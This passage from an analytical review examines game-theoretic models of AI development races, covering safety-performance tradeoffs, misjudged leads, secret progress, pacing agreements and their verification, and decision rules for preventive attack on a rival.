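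Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public information becomes safer than private information once decisiveness (m) falls far enough. In their example, with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, this happens when m is below 6. They argue that in a decisive race with public information, the two states perform almost equally, so a small cut in safety greatly increases a state's chance of winning. Lower decisiveness removes much of that gain, and both states quickly become more careful. When capabilities are private, the states' performances usually lie further apart, so a fall in decisiveness changes their chances less and they adjust more slowly. Some states also learn from public information that they are too far apart for cutting corners to be worthwhile.

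The claim that public information becomes safer may not hold in this example. To calculate the risk with private information, Emery-Xu and colleagues use the chance a state would have of winning if both sides chose the same level of safety. But more capable states choose more safety, so the gap in performance is narrower than the gap in capability. This changes the chance of winning when decisiveness is moderate, but not when the higher performance always wins. A rough calculation that solves for each state's best choice at m = 4, with the same μ and e, gives a risk of about 24% with private information and 31% with public information, whereas the article reports that public information is safer at this level of decisiveness. Lower decisiveness does reduce the risk in both cases.

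States can also misjudge decisiveness (m). If two evenly matched states both believe that m is 20 when it is actually 5, they will choose safety levels of 0.11 instead of 0.44, and the risk will rise from 56% to 89%. The model assumes that everyone knows m, but Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid and certain progress could make a race needlessly dangerous.

The first atomic bombs have been used to illustrate a rise in decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it was spending heavily to build one. The link between certainty and risk-taking is plausible, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which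 gave it another reason for secrecy and haste.

The historical examples of how information affects racing are harder to interpret. Sputnik revealed a narrow gap, and the United States sped up its own programme and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret, and its rivals did not respond by racing. But we don't know what the United States would have done without that information, or whether South Africa's neighbours would have raced if they had known about the weapons. They might not have been able to.

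For AI, decisiveness probably varies with what the developers are competing for. It is probably low for a slightly better chatbot and would be much higher for automated AI research if that let the first developer widen its lead.

The risk is also higher if the loser's technology can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues model this by making overall safety a weighted average of both sides' safety. Each state then has less reason to be careful, because its rival shares the benefit. In one example, nobody knows any capability, the higher performance always wins, μ is 1.44 and e is 0.9. If only the winner's safety counts, each state chooses a safety level of 0.8 and the risk is 20%. If both sides' safety counts equally, each chooses 0.44 and the risk is 56%. The version that counts both sides seems closer to AI, since a company that comes second usually still releases its model.

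### Acting on a wrong estimate

These two papers compare states or teams that know a capability exactly with others that don't know it at all. Neither studies an estimate that is roughly right, or one that is wrong but held with confidence. Armstrong and colleagues mention "fuzzy" information only as a possible refinement. The calculations below are not from either paper; they extend Armstrong and colleagues' model to a leader that misjudges its lead.

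Suppose enmity is 0.9 and the true lead is 0.3. The laggard knows the true lead and assumes the leader knows it too, so it chooses a safety level of 0.03. The leader is certain of its own estimate of the lead, right or wrong. Whichever of the two has the higher performance always wins, and the leader wins ties.

| Lead the leader believes it has | Leader's safety | Winner | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
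| 0.1 | 0.11 | Leader | 89% |
| 0.3 (correct) | 0.33 | Leader | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | Laggard | 97% |

A leader that underestimates its lead gives up safety it could have kept, while one that overestimates its lead takes more precautions and loses to a laggard that has taken almost none. The size of the overestimate hardly matters. A leader that believed its lead was 0.31 would also lose, because the laggard already matches the performance of a correctly informed leader.

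The result depends on what the laggard knows about the leader's mistake. If the laggard knew that the leader estimated its lead at 0.5, it could win with a safety level of just under 0.26 and would have no reason to go lower. The risk would then be 74% instead of 97%. The leader would still lose, so it would gain little from revealing its estimate.

Overestimating the lead does less harm in a less decisive race. The next table uses Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula for the chance of winning and keeps the other assumptions.

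| Lead the leader believes it has | Risk at m = 20 | Risk at m = 5 | Leader's chance of winning at m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84% | 55% | 73% |
| 0.3 (correct) | 73% | 50% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 47% | 48% |

At m = 5, the leader that overestimates its lead makes the race slightly safer. Its chance of winning falls, but it still wins almost half the time, and when it does, its AI is much safer than the AI of a leader with a correct estimate. At m = 20, it usually loses to a reckless laggard, and the overestimate makes a disaster more likely. An analyst therefore needs some idea of how decisive the race is to tell which direction of error is more dangerous.

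A leader may instead know that its estimate is uncertain. In the earlier race, where the higher performance always wins, it might think its lead is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.35. If it acts on 0.25, it chooses a safety level of 0.28 and is sure to win, which is worth 0.28. If it acts on 0.35, it chooses a safety level of 0.39 but wins only half the time, which is worth about 0.20. It will therefore act on 0.25, and the risk will be 72%, compared with an average of 67% if it knew its lead exactly.

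Greater uncertainty can have the opposite effect on the leader's choice. If the lead is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, acting as if it is 0.1 is worth 0.11 to the leader, while acting as if it is 0.5 is worth about 0.28, so the leader does better by assuming the larger lead. The risk is then 44% if the lead is 0.5 and 99% if it is 0.1, or 72% on average. Both calculations assume that the laggard still acts as if the leader knew the true lead. A laggard that understood the leader's uncertainty would probably change its own choice.

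### Secret progress and the timing of a release

In the models so far, each team chooses its level of safety once. A real developer also has to decide whether to release a model now or spend longer improving it, at the risk that its rival releases first. Secrecy might seem to be a reason to release early, since the rival could be ready at any time.

In *Preemption Games with Private Information*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011) studied this kind of decision for firms doing research and development. Each firm's progress changes by chance over time, and its rival can't see it. In the equilibria they calculated, firms wait longer than they would if progress were public, which delays the disclosure of innovations. But in some cases the firms still act sooner than they would if they colluded, so secrecy doesn't always remove the pressure to rush.

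A simple example suggests why. Suppose an invention is worth 100 today and 110 after another month of work, but nothing if a rival moves first. A firm that sees its rival is ready to move will act today. If the firm can't tell whether its rival is ready and puts the chance of being beaten this month at 5%, it expects 0.95 × 110 = 104.5 from waiting, compared with 100 from acting now. It should wait as long as it puts that chance below about 9%.

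*Potential competition in preemption games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti, 2012) reached a similar conclusion in a model where a firm doesn't know whether it has a competitor. Each competitor enters secretly at a random time and reveals itself only by moving, which ends the game. Under this uncertainty, firms tend to lose less profit by rushing to be first. The pressure to move can rise and then fall over time, or fall and then rise.

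Neither result means that a developer with bad evidence will wait. In the example above, a rumour that raised the estimated chance of being beaten from 5% to 10% would make the firm act today. If the rumour were false, the firm would have given up a month's work to forestall a move its rival could not make. A developer that had planned to use the month for safety testing would have skipped the testing.

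Secrecy can also keep a laggard in a race it would otherwise leave, as in the patent race where neither firm sees the other's current move. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an early draft of the article on decisiveness, summarises a model by Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir (2019) of a contest that unfolds over time. In that model, laggards work harder when they don't know how far their rivals have got than when they know they are behind. This extra effort may benefit a government that wants a vaccine, but it is unwelcome in a race to build a dangerous technology.

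### When a laggard deploys early

A laggard that knows it is behind may deploy a technology before it understands how to use it safely, rather than give up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models two rivals whose technical knowledge grows by chance from level 1 to level 3. In each period, a rival can wait or deploy a version of the technology that its knowledge allows. A version at the limit of the rival's knowledge is more likely to cause a disaster than a weaker version that the rival understands better. Deployment is completely safe only at level 3. Both rivals always see each other's level.

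A laggard is more willing to gamble when it fears defeat and when its inferior technology has a fair chance of winning. Suppose that waiting means certain defeat, and that deploying now has an 11% chance of causing a disaster and a 19% chance of winning. If neither happens, the laggard loses anyway. On Armstrong and colleagues' scale, where a disaster is worth 0 and a rival's victory 1 − e, the gamble is worthwhile if

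0.19 + 0.70(1 − e) > 1 − e,

which means that e must be above about 0.37. If the chance of winning were only 4%, e would have to be above 0.73. This is a simpler case than the one in the paper, where a laggard that waits may still catch up.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a race can become safer when a laggard catches up, if enmity is high and the laggard was already fairly capable. This differs from Armstrong and colleagues' finding that close races are always the most dangerous when the lead is known. In one example from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard at level 1 that deploys its best version has an 11% risk of causing a disaster. Once it reaches level 2, it can deploy an equally capable version with only a 1% risk. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard waits while it is behind, and catching up makes the race more dangerous.

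The two models make different assumptions about where safety comes from. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gets more safety only by giving up performance, and greater capability helps only if the rival doesn't share it. In Stafford and colleagues' model, knowledge makes a given level of performance safer. Both assumptions probably hold in part for AI developers. Longer testing slows them down, but a better understanding of how models behave could make a model safer without making it less useful.

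Misjudging the lead could also matter in this model, although Stafford and colleagues do not study this. A laggard that wrongly believes its rival is about to reach level 3 may think waiting is hopeless and deploy early. If the laggard knew that its rival was years away, it might wait and catch up.

Making a technology safer can also backfire. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, enmity is 0.3, the risk from deploying at the limit of one's knowledge starts at 18%, and the laggard prefers to wait. If researchers reduced the risk to 16%, both sides would deploy at their limit throughout the race, and the overall chance of disaster would rise. Further safety improvements would lower that chance again. The effect is weaker when enmity is high, because rivals already willing to deploy at their limit have less room to become more reckless.

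### People in a simulated race

The 2026 experiment *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han) tested whether people behave as these models assume. The main analysis covers 338 people recruited online, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company in a race lasting at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onward had a 20% chance of being the last. A safe choice moved a company forward 1 step and an unsafe choice moved it 1.5 steps, as in the game in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Unsafe choices also paid more in each round.

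The winner received a prize of 100 units, worth £2, but risked a setback that would wipe out everything it had earned in the game. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of the winner's choices that had been unsafe. If all of them had been unsafe, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the participant's group.

Both of the main preregistered predictions failed. The researchers expected people to be safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but participants made unsafe choices 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected a person's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe development, and it didn't. After seeing the early results, the researchers added a group with a maximum risk of 10%. Its participants chose unsafe development 64% of the time, about a third of a standard deviation more than each of the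 other groups.

The finding in the title comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers devised after seeing these results. In that analysis, participants' choices were most clearly related to the opponent's last move. In the fullest statistical model, a participant who had just played safe and would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing unsafe development had about a 65% chance if the opponent had just chosen it.

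The evidence that falling behind matters is weaker. When both players had chosen safety in the previous round, each step behind raised a 50% chance of an unsafe choice to about 57%. This result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and was not significant when the researchers left out first-round choices (p = 0.11). When the participant had chosen unsafe development in the previous round, being behind was instead estimated to make an unsafe choice less likely. In a simpler model with one average effect of position for all situations, being ahead went with slightly more unsafe choices, though the effect was not clearly different from zero.

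A different statistical method, which the researchers had chosen in advance to study attitudes to risk, also gave less certain results. After two safe choices, the effects of the opponent's last move and of falling behind were both in the expected direction, but neither quite reached the usual 5% significance threshold. Participants' positions also depended on their own earlier choices, since unsafe development was the faster way to get ahead, so the data can't show how the same person would have behaved in a different position.

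A setback harmed only the participant who had taken the risk. In a real race, a disaster could also harm the rival and people outside the race. This wider harm might make developers more careful, or less careful if most of it fell on others.

The experiment doesn't test how wrong estimates affect behavior. After every round, participants saw both companies' exact progress, earnings, last choices and accumulated risk, so nobody could mistake a lead for a deficit or miss an opponent's unsafe choice. Participants responded strongly to their opponent's last move, which suggests that a false report of an unsafe choice could also lead to unsafe development. Researchers could test this by showing participants noisy or delayed information about their opponent's progress and choices.

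## Agreeing to slow down when a rival's conduct is seen late

Some heads of AI companies have said they would slow down if their rivals did too. In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would also pause. Amodei agreed, but Fudenberg and Koh quote him as adding that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for *pacing*, or deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up. In September, Amodei argued for pacing in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the heads of several other American AI companies soon supported him, while critics warned that government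 intervention might mainly protect established companies.

An agreement to slow down is hard to keep unless each side can tell in time whether the other has slowed. Earlier proposals faced the same difficulty. In *Coordinated pausing*, for example, Alaga and Schuett proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause together when a model fails. A failed test shows when to pause, but each developer still has to find out whether the others have paused.

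### A ceiling when rivals can see each other stop

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms advance at the same speed until each stops for good. As long as either is still advancing, a disaster may wipe out both firms' future profits. The chance of this per unit of time, called the *hazard*, rises with the technology of the more advanced firm. The hazard comes only from developing the technology, so it ends once both firms have stopped, and they go on earning profits from what they have built.

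A firm compares the hazard with the proportional gain in its profits. If a little more progress would raise all its future profits by 1% but carry a 2% chance of losing them, the firm would rather stop, provided its rival stopped too.

In one example, the firms compete for shares of a market. A firm's prize grows with its own technology at a rate β, and γ sets how strongly its share depends on being ahead. When the firms are level, a small advance raises a firm's profit at a rate of β + γ/2, where β comes from the larger prize and γ/2 from the larger share. The hazard starts at λ₀ and grows at a rate κ, so it is λ₀e^(κt) when the technology has reached level t. The gain equals the hazard at

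t = (1/κ) × ln((β + γ/2)/λ₀).

With β = 0.3, γ = 1, λ₀ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4, this gives 2.5 × ln 4, or about 3.5.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond this ceiling in any equilibrium. A firm that was alone at the ceiling would want to stop, because going further would risk more than it gained. Each firm knows this about the other, so either can end the race by stopping.

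With these values, the hazard adds up to 1.5 by the time the firms reach the ceiling, so the chance that disaster comes first is 1 − e^(−1.5) = 78%. A firm whose rival had never started would stop at about 1.9, with a 44% chance of disaster before then. Fudenberg and Koh show that, unless disaster comes first, the more advanced firm always stops between these two points. In the equilibrium they calculate for these values, both firms go all the way to the ceiling.

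The result also depends on firms stopping permanently, but a real developer can resume work after a pause. If firms could restart, the threat of a renewed race might lead them to stop earlier or keep them racing past the ceiling. Fudenberg and Koh leave this case to future work.

They also consider a technology that stays dangerous after development ends. Stopping doesn't remove the danger already created, so firms respond to how fast the hazard is growing rather than to its level. Adding the same amount to the hazard at every level of technology would make firms race for longer, because they would have less future profit to protect.

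### Slow detection and endless racing

Now suppose a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. News arrives at a rate ω, so the average delay, or detection lag, is 1/ω. A firm that stops first falls behind during this lag and remains exposed to disaster because its rival is still advancing.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a firm's profits grow at a rate of 0.5 with its own progress and shrink at a rate of 0.25 with its rival's. The discount rate is 0.1, and the hazard rate of disaster during a race is constant at 1, so a race lasts one unit of time on average. If current profit is 1 per unit of time, stopping together is worth 10 to each firm and racing forever is worth 1.18. Stopping first is worth 0.74 if the rival never notices, but its value approaches 10 as the rival's delay in noticing shrinks to zero.

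With an average lag of 5, stopping first is worth 1.94, which is more than racing forever. With an average lag of 20, it is worth 1.07, which is less than racing. If each firm then expects the other to race until it sees its rival stop, neither has a reason to stop first, so racing until disaster is an equilibrium. Stopping together is also an equilibrium and would leave both firms far better off, but neither can bring it about alone.

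In this example, stopping is worthwhile up to an average lag of 15, which is 15 times as long as the average race. At that lag, the rival has only about a 6% chance of noticing the stop before disaster, but that is enough because a joint stop is worth so much more than a race. With a hazard of 0.6 instead of 1, the limit falls to a lag of 7. Cooperation can survive slower detection when the technology is more dangerous, since there is less to gain from racing.

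Even when detection is fast enough to rule out endless racing, each firm prefers to stop second, so both may continue past the ceiling for a while as they wait for each other to stop. Fudenberg and Koh show that with detection this fast, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average detection lag.

### When faster detection prevents an early stop

Faster detection can also make an agreement harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh show this by adding the possibility that a rival will never stop, whatever it sees. They define *trust* as a firm's belief that its rival is willing to stop at all.

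Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop, and the other values are the same as before. The firms could agree to stop on the same date, or one could stop first and hope that the other follows. The table shows what each choice is worth, calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas. For the first two choices, the calculation assumes that a willing rival keeps to the agreed date. For the last two, it assumes that a willing rival keeps racing until it sees the other firm stop.

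| Average detection lag | Stop on the agreed date | Keep going until the rival has clearly stopped | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With a lag of 4, keeping to the date is better than waiting for proof, so the firms can stop together. Racing forever is also an equilibrium, because neither firm would stop first.

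When the lag falls to 1, a firm that waits for proof gets it sooner, and waiting becomes the better choice. But if both firms wait, neither gets any proof. Stopping first is still worth less than racing, so every equilibrium is a race until disaster.

With a lag of 0.5, stopping first becomes slightly better than racing, and a race until disaster is no longer certain, though it may still be likely. Fudenberg and Koh's formula allows a chance of up to 90% that two willing firms race forever at this lag, and up to 30% even if detection is immediate.

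This problem arises only when trust is fairly low. If each firm saw a 50% chance that its rival was willing to stop, then at all three lags it would do better to stop on the agreed date than to wait for proof, and better to stop first than to race. Between suspicious rivals, though, a modest improvement in monitoring could undermine a joint stop without making either side willing to go first.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

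Most proposals for pacing would let developers continue at a lower speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models firms that can change speed at any time. Its safety threshold is the level of capability that current safety work can handle, and it rises at a fixed speed g. Disaster is possible only above the threshold, and a firm that pauses there remains at risk until safety work catches up.

Firms that pace advance exactly as fast as the threshold. Suppose g is half of full speed. A firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 with its own progress and shrink at a rate of 1 with its rival's. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the hazard be the same at any distance above the threshold. There are then three cases:

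- If the hazard is below 0.5, the firms race. Racing together makes each firm's profits grow faster than pacing together by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5, which is more than enough to compensate for the risk.
- If the hazard is above 1, racing together is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is. A firm whose rival races regardless gives up 0.5 × 2 = 1 in profit growth by slowing down, and the hazard it avoids is now larger.
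- Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Each firm is willing to pace if the other does, but not if the other keeps racing.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If the threshold rose at three-quarters of full speed, the two limits would fall to 0.25 and 0.5.

In the middle range, a small difference in payoff can be enough to keep the leader racing. In one of the paper's examples, the leader gets 0.3448 from racing throughout and 0.3396, about 1.5% less, from pacing until its racing rival catches up.

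The paper's version of pacing also requires a leader to let its rival catch up. The leader will do this only if safety work is not too far behind capability. If capability is already well above the threshold, waiting for safety would take so long that the leader prefers to keep racing, even at the risk of disaster. A pacing agreement may therefore be easier to reach early than late.

### What a hidden breach is worth

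One way to sustain an agreed pace is for each firm to threaten to race if the other speeds up. The threat is weaker if the breach stays hidden. In a second version of the model, others see a firm's new capability only after a deployment lag L. A firm that secretly runs at full speed can gain a lead of

L × (1 − g)

before its rival finds out. Only the excess over the agreed pace counts, because the rival is also moving forward at speed g. The cheating firm then keeps its lead during the race that follows.

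The firms can sustain the agreement despite a much longer lag when the danger is higher. With the values above, a discount rate of 3 and a hazard of 0.9, the paper's formula gives a maximum lag of 0.61 units of time. Lowering the hazard to 0.6 reduces the maximum to 0.09. These units do not correspond to months, but the comparison shows that prompt disclosure matters most when the danger is barely high enough to justify pacing. Once the hazard reaches 1, the firms can sustain pacing however long the lag.

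The model assumes that an AI system earns no profit and creates no risk until its release. In practice, companies use their best systems internally, so a secret breach could be more rewarding and more dangerous than the formula implies.

The best models have recently gained 14 to 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At that rate, three months of unseen work adds about 3.6 points. The hidden lead would be all 3.6 points if the agreement required a complete pause, or about 1.8 points if it allowed half speed.

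Rivals might still miss the breach once the model was public, because the gap between two index scores can have a standard error of about 2.8 points. A developer that ran at full speed under a half-speed agreement would take more than nine months to get two standard errors ahead of the agreed path. With a three-month deployment lag, outsiders relying on test scores might need a year to be reasonably sure it had cheated.

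### Uncertainty about the technology and mistakes about a rival

Uncertainty can also help an agreement, depending on what the countries are uncertain about. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 preprint, finds that moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is attainable makes a moratorium easier to sustain. The two countries in its model choose only once, so the model doesn't include delays in detecting a rival's conduct. It allows the harm from losing control of the technology to exceed the value of a safe victory.

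Suppose the countries are level and a country that loses the race gets nothing. With σ, the paper's measure of technological uncertainty, at 0.1, pausing together is an equilibrium if the cost C is at least 1.6, and racing together stops being one when C reaches 8.9. With σ at 0.2, these thresholds fall to 0.8 and 2.2.

The formulas don't fully support the paper's interpretation of σ. One of the countries always wins, so the model rules out the possibility that superintelligence is unattainable. σ changes how much a small advantage affects the chance of winning. It is the inverse of decisiveness in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, so raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 is the same as lowering decisiveness from 10 to 5. The result is better understood as showing that countries have less reason to break a pause when a little extra speed is less likely to decide the race.

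A mistake about a rival's position, by contrast, can destroy an agreement or strengthen it, depending on the direction of the mistake. Suppose C is 2, σ is 0.1, and the countries are level. If both know this, they can sustain a pause. But a country that believes it is 0.1 behind will keep to the pause only if C is at least 2.8. If both countries make this mistake, both will race, because C is only 2. If each instead believes it is 0.1 ahead, each will keep to the pause as long as C is at least 0.4.

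Uncertainty about who is ahead seems to help a pause hold, at least in this example. A country would lose 0.05 by breaking the pause if it were sure the two were level, and about 0.07 if it thought it was equally likely to be 0.1 ahead or 0.1 behind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* conjectures that such uncertainty leaves more room for a moratorium, but does not test the idea. This may not hold generally, since in Armstrong and colleagues' model, not knowing a rival's capability sometimes makes a race more dangerous.

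### How long a pause can last

In Gan's scenario, both sides keep adding chips during a pause, so the follower needs less time to catch up and the leader has less time to respond to a breach. Gan uses this to calculate how much monitoring an agreement needs and when it becomes too expensive.

Pausing together is worth 2.5 to each country in Gan's example, and racing together is worth 1.0. A country that secretly resumes work gets 3.2 if it succeeds. If the other country finds out in time, it restarts its own programme, and both get 1.0. Cheating doesn't pay if the chance q of timely discovery satisfies

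q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5,

which means that q must be at least 32%.

If monitoring detects a secret programme at an average rate of m per month, the probability of detecting it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). When w is 12, m must be 0.032 for a 32% chance of detection, which is one detection every 31 months on average. A shorter w requires a higher m to keep the same chance. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 times m, and pausing together instead of racing increases it by 1.5, so neither country will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.056.

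| Months since the pause began | Months the follower needs to catch up | Discovery rate needed per month | Will both countries pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to month 31.8, while doubling the cost means the agreement is never worthwhile. If a country needs a month to restart its programme after discovering a breach, the limit falls to month 14.8. If the agreement also commits both countries to the same amount of safety research, it can last until month 25.5, because pausing together is then safer and so more valuable.

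An agreement between near equals is harder. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it can catch up so quickly that no agreement is possible at Gan's baseline cost. The leader might cheat as well. Gan initially assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond to the leader. If that time also shrinks as the leader adds chips, the limit can fall to month 12.4.

Gan's condition ensures only that a country doesn't gain on average by cheating. With the least monitoring that meets it, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that chance to 10% at the start of the pause would take a discovery rate of 0.19 a month, more than three times the rate the countries would pay for.

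The threat to restart the race also has to be believable. Gan's example uses milder risks than the scenario it is based on, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. With the scenario's own risks, a country that discovered a breach in the first six months would rather let its rival continue than race again. Its threat becomes believable only after safety research has made a race less dangerous, so the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

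These dates depend on payoffs and costs that Gan chose for illustration, so they can't predict how long a real treaty would last. But they raise a problem for Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for the United States and China to pause from 2035 to 2040. With Gan's main figures, support for a pause would run out less than a third of the way through those five years.

### Ways to shorten the lag

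*Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests *embedded evaluators*, independent experts who work inside a company and follow its unreleased models. The news agency ANI reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had committed to embedded evaluators and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had promised to do the same. Such access can reveal models that have been private for months, as it did during METR's 11 weeks inside Anthropic.

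METR's assessment also shows that evaluators would have to report continuously to catch a breach early, because a developer gaining 14 to 15 index points a year gains about 3 in 11 weeks. They would also need a more precise measure of speed. If an agreement had capped Anthropic's progress at 1.5 times its earlier rate, METR's estimate of 1.9 would have suggested a breach but would not have firmly established one, because 1.5 was within the 95% interval. Evaluators in American companies also can't reassure the United States and China about each other unless both governments trust them and let them in.

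Regular reports on internal capability would be less intrusive. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes disclosure rules that Anthropic has proposed. Developers of the most capable models would publish a risk report at least every six months and tell a government agency about serious security incidents within 15 days. Within six months of the rules taking effect, they would have to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing the most lenient one.

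These rules have only been proposed, and six months between reports is a long time when checking a slowdown. A developer that broke a complete pause just after one report could gain about 7 points before the next. Under the 90-day reporting that Charnock and colleagues recommend, it could gain about 3.6 points. The 15-day rule for security incidents might not help, since a company can speed up its research without having one.

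Compute verification would be used to detect the resources behind a breach. Under Plan A, as Gan describes it, each side would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Companies would be allowed to train models only in audited clusters. This could reveal a secret programme long before it released anything, but only if inspectors could find undeclared chips and tell research from other uses. Gan calculates how often monitoring would have to succeed, but not whether existing technology could succeed that often.

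Gan's model also leaves out false alarms, which could end an agreement that nobody had broken. If monitoring had a 1% chance of raising a false alarm each month, there would be a 30% chance of at least one during a 36-month pause. Checking each alarm would reduce the risk of ending the agreement by mistake but leave less time to respond to a real breach.

The United States and China have also begun to set up a direct channel for AI incidents. The US government announced it and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to Axios. The Chinese government called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides planned another exchange by November. The channel could help a government explain a suspicious data centre or ask about an accident before the other side reacts. But it relies on what each government chooses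 to say, so it can't replace inspections as evidence that a rival has slowed.

### Disclosure can help a rival catch up

The information that proves a developer has kept its promise may also help its rivals. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare partly because the openness needed to verify an agreement can threaten a country's security. His model includes the resources that monitoring requires but not this security risk.

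The omission matters because copying accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress in Gan's scenario. In the earlier example, a follower 6 points behind caught up in about 12 months. If disclosure made copying 50% faster, the follower would catch up in less than 10. The leader would learn about a breach sooner but have over two months less to respond.

How serious this is depends on what the developer discloses and to whom. A rival learns little about the technology from the number of chips a company uses for training, but it could learn a great deal from a description of the company's methods. Companies could therefore give details to an inspector who tells the other side only whether they have kept to the agreed limit. Tighter security against theft and copying would also help. In Gan's scenario, halving the speed of copying lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months.

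Rivals who cannot see the details find the inspector's conclusion harder to check. Readers of METR's assessment have the same difficulty with the evidence Anthropic redacted, though those who trust METR can still rely on its judgment. An American or Chinese government deciding whether to continue a pause would likewise have to trust an inspector whose evidence it could not see.

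## Judging whether an uncertain estimate justifies preventive attack

A government that can't confirm that a rival has slowed down may consider stopping it by force. Political scientists have studied this choice mostly in the case of nuclear weapons, where one state has to decide whether to attack before another finishes building a bomb.

### Why a coming shift in power can cause war

Fighting destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so it is not obvious why rational governments do it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that under very broad conditions there is a settlement both sides would prefer to fighting. He argued that rational states miss such a settlement for essentially two reasons. They may have private information and a reason to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to keeping the deal. The second reason, called the *commitment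 problem*, explains preventive war.

Suppose states A and B share a resource that yields 1 unit a year for ten years. If they fight now, A has a 70% chance of winning, the winner takes everything, and each side loses 1 unit to the fighting. Fighting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 to A and 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 to B, so both would do better with a peaceful split of 7 and 3.

Suppose a new technology will raise B's chance of winning to 70% in a year. Fighting will then be worth 0.7 × 9 − 1 = 5.3 to B, so B will insist on at least 5.3 of the 9 units that are left. Even if A takes all of the first year's yield, it can get at most 1 + 3.7 = 4.7 by waiting, but 6 by attacking now. B would promise to accept 3 units, because a war now would leave it with 2. But B would gain by breaking that promise once it was stronger, and no higher authority could enforce it.

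A smaller shift would not cause a war. If B's chance of winning rose only to 50%, A could get up to 6.5 by waiting. With these costs, war breaks out only if B's chance will rise above about 56%.

A and B know everything about each other in this example, so better intelligence would not help them. Errors matter more for Fearon's other cause of war, private information. His example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50% chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about its own untested army. It couldn't correct the Russians' mistake, because they would not have believed a mere announcement, and revealing its war plans would have made the plans less likely to work.

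Powell (2006) argues that preventive and preemptive war arise from the same basic mechanism. A state that will lose the advantage of striking first also faces a sudden loss of power if it waits.

### A decision rule

A real government doesn't know that a shift in power is coming. It has an estimate, and a simple rule can show how high that estimate has to be. Attacking beats doing nothing only if

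p × q × L > C,

where p is the chance that the rival is about to gain a decisive lead, q is the chance that an attack would stop it, L is the loss that stopping it would avoid, and C is the cost of attacking. If C is 20, L is 100 and q is 0.5, then p has to be above 20 ÷ 50 = 40%.

In the earlier example of a rival's new data centre, the estimate was 23% if the two signs of progress had the same cause and 44% if they were independent. At 23%, an attack would prevent an expected loss of 11.5 but cause a loss of 20. At 44%, it would prevent an expected loss of 22, which is more than it would cause. The decision whether to attack would therefore depend on whether, for instance, two intelligence reports came from the same informant.

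When the probability that a rival is close to a decisive lead is 44%, an attack would usually be a mistake. Of every 100 such attacks, 56 would hit a rival that was not close, 22 would hit one that was close but fail to stop it, and 22 would succeed. Attacking is still the better choice under the rule because the loss avoided in those 22 successes is so large.

Small changes in q matter as much as changes in p. If q were 0.4, the threshold would be 50%, and if q were 0.2, the government should not attack even if it were certain that the rival was close. Intelligence agencies tend to argue about p, but questioning generals about q could be just as effective in helping a government avoid a bad war.

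The rule reflects only the factors the analyst includes, so deaths in the attacked country affect the result only if the analyst counts them in C. An attack that passes the test may still be illegal.

### The value of waiting and the danger of surprise

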